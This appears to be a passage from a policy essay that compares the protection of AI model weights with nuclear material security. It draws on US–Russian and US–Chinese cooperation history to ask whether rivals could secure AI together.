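Model weights are more like the secret design of a nuclear weapon than like uranium. A spy can copy a design without removing it, its owner may never find out, and nobody can take the knowledge back. Governments therefore rely on security clearances and need-to-know rules to protect designs, and SL5 calls for protecting model weights as strongly as Top Secret information.

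However, stolen weights are much easier to use than a stolen weapon design. As Sastry and colleagues point out, a design is of little use without nuclear material, whereas running a model takes relatively few chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them can hold a 1-terabyte model, and about four can hold the 4-bit version. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, anyone could own 16 H100s without declaring them. Chip controls are therefore a weak second line of defence if weights leak, unlike the strong one that controls on HEU and plutonium provide if a weapon design leaks.

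Developers' training methods are a better match for weapon designs. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, while a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. For a rival who has all three, the method may be more useful than the weights, because it can improve every model the rival builds afterwards.

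Training methods are also harder to guard than weights, because an employee can reveal an important idea in casual conversation but can't memorise a terabyte of numbers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the knowledge among separate teams so that no single insider has all of it. Their highest security level also includes travel restrictions and possibly on-site living quarters. Weights need less drastic measures because a developer can keep them on a few servers.

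### Open weights and distillation

Protecting model weights from theft is pointless once their developer has published them for anyone to download, as some developers do. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, researchers think China's embrace of open-weight models is closing its capability gap with the United States. A smaller gap reduces the value of guarding the leading models. If a developer publishes an equally capable model six months after a secret one appears, even perfect security keeps that capability out of general reach for only six months.

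Competitors can also imitate a secret model through distillation, which means sending it a large number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Locks, two-party authorisation and checks on who opens the weight file don't prevent this, because distillation doesn't require access to the weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to the three US agencies, six companies based in China used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

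A model's answers can also reveal some of its weights. Through ordinary paid access, researchers have recovered the embedding matrix, one component of a model, from several OpenAI models. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether anyone could extract a whole model this way, with opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

Developers can make distillation harder by limiting how many questions each customer asks and looking for suspicious patterns across all accounts, since a competitor may open many under false names. This is more like a chip seller checking its buyers than guarding a vault. It is difficult to do well because a question asked to train a rival model can look like any other. However, a competitor that uses distillation still needs enough chips to train a model.

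## How the United States and Russia worked together, and whether AI rivals could

The United States helped Russia build up its MPC&A because material stolen in Russia could have ended up in a bomb used against Americans. In November 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the Senate passed the Nunn–Lugar Act, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December, according to the timeline in *25 Years of Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Budjeryn, Saradzhyan and Tobey, 2017). The act set aside $400 million of the existing defence budget for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. Only about $10 million of this went to MPC&A, according to *Striking a Balance* (Talmadge, 2005), a history of the programme based partly on interviews with American and Russian participants.

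### From Elektrostal to Building 116

The two governments began with formal negotiations, which achieved very little. The U.S. Defense Department held the money, the Energy Department managed the work and the State Department approved the travel, so all three had to agree on a position before anyone could present it to the Russians. A senior American official said this allowed about one significant exchange every few months. The Russian negotiators distrusted American motives and would not admit that their country had trouble controlling its material.

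In September 1993, after nearly two years, the United States and Russia agreed on a first project. It covered a fuel production line at the Elektrostal plant for low-enriched uranium, which can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment. The agreement did nothing to protect the thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU) at the same site.

Meanwhile, American and Russian weapons scientists had gotten to know each other through joint arms-control experiments in the late 1980s and physics experiments in 1993. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, wanted to extend this work to MPC&A, but the Energy Department restricted the laboratories to pure science. In April 1994, a new under secretary, Charles Curtis, told Hecker to go ahead and promised to find the money. Russian approval took a weekend of telephone calls. Within six weeks, Hecker was signing contracts at Arzamas-16,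 a closed city with a nuclear weapons design institute.

By the end of 1994, the scientists had also largely completed a model system at Building 116 of the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow. The building contained a large amount of HEU, and for several years only a decrepit chain-link fence and an unarmed night watchman had protected it. The laboratories had spent less than $2 million in all.

The Kurchatov system helped persuade the managers of other sites. Experts from the Ministry of Atomic Energy (Minatom), which ran most of Russia's nuclear complex, attended a demonstration in February 1995, and the minister later had the exhibits moved to his office to show other officials. Half the equipment was Russian, and Russian and American scientists had written the plan together in both languages, so the system did not look like something the Americans had imposed. In later projects, the scientists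 consulted Russia's security service, the FSB, early, which made the FSB less likely to veto the result.

By the end of 1996, the laboratories were working at nine sites, eight of which held more than a tonne of HEU. The formal programme reached 17 others, most of which held less material or did less sensitive work. One of those 17 was Luch, where upgrades began in 1996, four years after Smirnov's thefts.

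### Assurances in place of access

Russian law barred Americans from the most secret buildings, so they could not check in person whether the equipment they had paid for was there. In late 1995 the laboratories agreed on a substitute, which they called assurances. Russian officials would certify the work in writing, the institutes would send technical reports, and staff would supply photographs and videotape of the equipment in use. Work began on this basis in the most sensitive buildings at Arzamas-16 and at Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's other weapons design centre. In the winter of 1997–98, the two governments agreed in writing to work on the same basis at the four plants that assembled and dismantled warheads.

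Assurances would be poor evidence for an IAEA inspector, because a government that wanted to cheat could stage a video. But the United States was paying for equipment that protected the Russian managers too, not trying to catch Russia hiding plutonium. The main risk was that the managers would leave the equipment unused or spend the money on something else. In 2005 Swiss police arrested a former head of Minatom, Yevgeny Adamov, whom American prosecutors accused of diverting $9 million from a nuclear security project. A Russian court later convicted him of fraud.

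In 1999 the Energy Department decided that assurances were not enough. It refused to sign new contracts at the two design centres and the four warhead plants unless Americans could go inside, which Russian law did not allow. That October, the two governments signed another agreement accepting assurances, but the department still refused to sign new contracts. Its refusal reduced the risk of wasting money but left some of Russia's largest stocks of plutonium and HEU without further upgrades.

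### Why progress slowed

Funding grew from more than $40 million in 1995 to almost $115 million in 1997 and over $170 million in 2001, but progress slowed. By 2005, after 13 years and more than a billion dollars, the two countries had adequately secured less than half of the vulnerable material in the former Soviet Union. Talmadge, using figures from Matthew Bunn and Anthony Weir, calculated that securing the rest would take another 13 years at that pace.

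Talmadge blames central control. From 1997, Energy Department officials took authority away from the laboratories. The next year they wrote standard rules for every Russian site without consulting any Russians, and applied them to projects already under way. In Moscow, the FSB also tightened its control after Vladimir Putin became its head in 1998, and Americans who had visited many times now waited six weeks for a visa. The American officials had some good reasons to step in, since the laboratories had chosen projects without clear priorities and had sometimes pushed their own products.

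Talmadge rejects the simpler explanation for the slowdown, that the two countries did the easy sites first and then ran out of them. The laboratories started with some of the most sensitive sites in Russia, and work after 1997 slowed at easy and difficult sites alike. The best evidence comes from a separate programme for the Russian navy, run by a small American team with Russian colleagues who insisted on keeping the same people throughout. The programme received less than a tenth of the money spent between 1996 and 1999, yet by January 2001 it had begun upgrades at every naval site with weapons-usable material. American teams could enter all the naval fuel buildings, but only 27% of the buildings at the weapons laboratories.

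The naval programme does not prove that central control caused the slowdown elsewhere. The navy had a strong motive to cooperate because thieves had taken HEU from it in the early 1990s, and it had an admiral who could deal with the FSB. Talmadge answers that other sites had suffered thefts at least as serious without becoming as cooperative. But work that started at a sensitive site was not necessarily finished, and the Russians may have begun with the buildings they minded opening least. Some of the evidence also comes from laboratory scientists, who had reason to prefer an account in which the laboratories did well.

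Bukharin, Bunn and Luongo (2000), in *Renewing the Partnership*, had already made many of the same criticisms. They credited the programme with major successes but objected to the sidelining of the laboratories and the refusal to accept assurances. Apart from the question of who was in charge, they also blamed delay on the size of the job, which had turned out to be much larger than anyone first thought, and on planned budgets that had not grown to match.

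Bukharin and colleagues also found that accounting had made much less progress than physical protection. Site managers had reason to avoid a careful count, because they could get into trouble if it did not match the old paper records. The report therefore proposed an amnesty during which staff could count, tag and seal every container without being punished for discrepancies.

Progress then sped up. In February 2005, Presidents Bush and Putin set a deadline of the end of 2008 for completing physical security upgrades, including at 97 sites that held nuclear material or warheads. The Energy Department announced that it had finished all 50 naval sites in October 2006, and Mayak, a large plutonium complex, in November 2008. Talmadge's 13-year projection was too pessimistic. Orders from political leaders had worked, which counts against a theory that blames central control, although Talmadge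 had always said that the programme needed their support.

### How cooperation ended

Russia also had to keep the new systems running. In the winter of 1998–99, the United States had to provide emergency money to keep guards at their posts and equipment switched on. Bukharin and colleagues recommended that the United States pay for the first two or three years of operation at each site, and use that time to get Russia to commit firmly to paying afterwards. In 2010 the two countries opened a centre at Arzamas-16 to train the staff who ran the systems.

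It is unclear how well Russia has maintained them. In the foreword to the 2017 timeline, Tobey credits Russia with considerably improving nuclear security, but notes that weapons-grade material had been found outside authorised control as recently as 2011.

Russia let the main agreement on the programme expire in June 2013 and accepted a much narrower one. Relations worsened after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. That November, it told the United States that it would approve no new nuclear security projects for 2015, and on 16 December it ended the remaining agreement. Cooperation stopped at most Russian sites, so American teams can no longer check the equipment they helped install there.

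### The attempt with China

The United States also tried to work on MPC&A with China, now its main rival in AI. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that security at the China Institute of Atomic Energy was lax or non-existent when he first visited in 1994. Over the next few years, American and Chinese laboratories held workshops together. In June 1998, they held a week-long demonstration of a complete MPC&A system in Beijing.

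This programme never had the freedom of the early Russian one. Officials from six American agencies sat on the group that oversaw it. The two sides also wanted different things. China's weapons scientists were more interested in basic physics than in MPC&A, and according to their former director, only about 100 of 20,000 employees worked on MPC&A.

In 1999 a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen the designs of advanced American warheads. Suspicion fell on Los Alamos, and China broke off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories. An official review under Admiral David Jeremiah confirmed that China had obtained secret warhead information by spying, but advised against cutting scientific contacts. Hecker, who has an interest in the matter, says nobody has proved the accusations against Los Alamos.

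China later offered to resume work with its weapons laboratories if the United States stated in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials would say "legal" but not "beneficial". Work on civilian sites did resume, and a nuclear security training centre built with American help opened near Beijing in 2016. Rivalry has since derailed official contact on nuclear security too, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026). NTI held a meeting of American and Chinese experts at the centre in July.

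### Could the United States and China secure AI together?

Few proposals for AI take Nunn–Lugar or MPC&A as their model. Writers on US–Chinese cooperation more often cite permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) notes that the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. American experts could explain the locks without revealing how their weapons worked. Helping a rival protect its model weights would be more like MPC&A, because it would involve the rival's buildings, staff and records.

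The programme in Russia worked when site managers wanted to prevent theft, both countries feared the same thieves, the United States could pay, and the scientists trusted each other. Most of these conditions are missing between the United States and China in AI.

Many Chinese developers publish their weights, though they may still want to guard stronger, unreleased models. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) finds that the United States and China agree more on managing the risks of open models than people usually assume. But those risks mostly concern what people do with a model after its release, and better security would not reduce them.

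A bigger obstacle is that the United States and China don't fear the same thieves. In the 1990s, the American and Russian governments both worried about people like Smirnov, who might sell uranium to anyone. The most capable potential thieves of American model weights include Chinese intelligence agencies, and Chinese developers have to worry about American ones, so a government that helped secure the other's weights would be helping to keep out its own spies.

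Some strategies for AI even depend on rivals being able to sabotage or observe each other's projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that major powers restrain each other by threatening sabotage, while denying chips and weights to terrorists and other rogue actors. A government that relied on this threat would not want its rival's data centres to be too secure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests early agreements against secret or hardened AI projects, since countries that cannot see each other's work may not trust each other.

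The two countries might avoid much of this conflict by sharing advice only up to RAND's SL3, which covers criminals and insiders but not the leading intelligence agencies. Criminals would then find it harder to steal weights, and each government would lose only the part of its spying ability that relies on recruiting insiders. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, in which members of a long-running US–Chinese dialogue discuss a similar common interest, asks whether the two governments could coordinate against misuse of AI by such groups.

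Security help can also reveal weaknesses. An American who learned that Building 116 had a bad fence still had to get to Moscow to exploit it, whereas a hacker could exploit a flaw in a developer's access controls from anywhere. Software supplied by a rival might also give that rival access, which a fence does not, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival could hide a back door in jointly developed infrastructure. Exchanging written procedures and letting each side build its own systems would be safer. Bucknall and colleagues likewise consider shared protocols and verification methods among the most suitable subjects for cooperation.

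RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) raises the further objection that techniques for making AI safer can also make it more capable. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it more useful as well as better behaved. This objection applies less to protecting weights, because requiring a second person to approve copying them does not make the model more capable. But RAND also compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage a driver to go faster. A developer with well-guarded weights might likewise feel freer to build a dangerous model.

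The effect on intelligence is hard to predict, because better security could end a source of information while working together can provide a new one. Hecker says that the United States lost one of its few ways to learn about China's nuclear weapons programme when the exchange ended. The FSB saw reason to restrict cooperation because it suspected that American scientists were gathering intelligence. A government would have to compare what it learns from visits with what it already gets from spying, and it could not discuss that openly with the other side.

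Money would give the United States much less influence over China than it did over Russia. Hecker expected turmoil like Russia's in China's nuclear complex in the 1990s, but did not find it. China's leading AI companies can also pay for their own security, so the United States would have to offer something else. Advanced chips would be attractive, but offering them would mean negotiating over export controls, which MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advise leaving out of the talks.

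Scientific contact is the most promising of the four conditions. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do. But co-writing papers does not give them access to the people who guard a company's weights, and official contact has been limited.

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue proposed after the 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi to be a modest exchange of technical practice. They recommend sending senior officials with technical experts, partly because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. This is close to the balance Talmadge recommends for MPC&A. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, proposes an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns. The phone line could help officials on both sides get to know each other before they try something harder, though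 it would not protect any weights.

Even a good working relationship would be politically fragile. The Russian naval programme survived partly because it was small and few officials thought it worth fighting over. A US–Chinese programme to protect AI models would attract far more attention, and a single spying scandal could end it, as one ended an earlier US–Chinese programme in 1999.

### Helping a country's own AI companies

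The Russian experience is easier to apply when a government helps AI companies in its own country. The government and the companies fear many of the same thieves, and the government can pay for security without worrying about strengthening a rival. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how well the US government could respond to AI threats, includes a scenario in which a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model from an American developer.

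The company would lose part of its commercial lead in a theft, but other people would suffer most of the harm if the thief used the model for an attack, so the company will probably spend too little on security. Russian site managers posed a similar problem because they had little money and many other uses for it. Bukharin and colleagues recommended favouring sites with good MPC&A when awarding American contracts, and strengthening Russian regulators so that they could fine or close sites with poor MPC&A. A government could likewise help pay for a secure data centre, then make good security a condition of its contracts with the company.

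Assurances might also be useful, because a company may not want officials to see its code or unreleased models. It could instead give them access logs, certificates and reports from outside testers. But a government has more power over a company on its own territory than the United States had over Minatom, and could insist on an inspection if the documents looked doubtful. The government could also have its own hackers try to steal the weights. Bukharin and colleagues complained that the Russian programme had done little realistic testing of this kind, so nobody knew how well many of the new systems would stop a thief.
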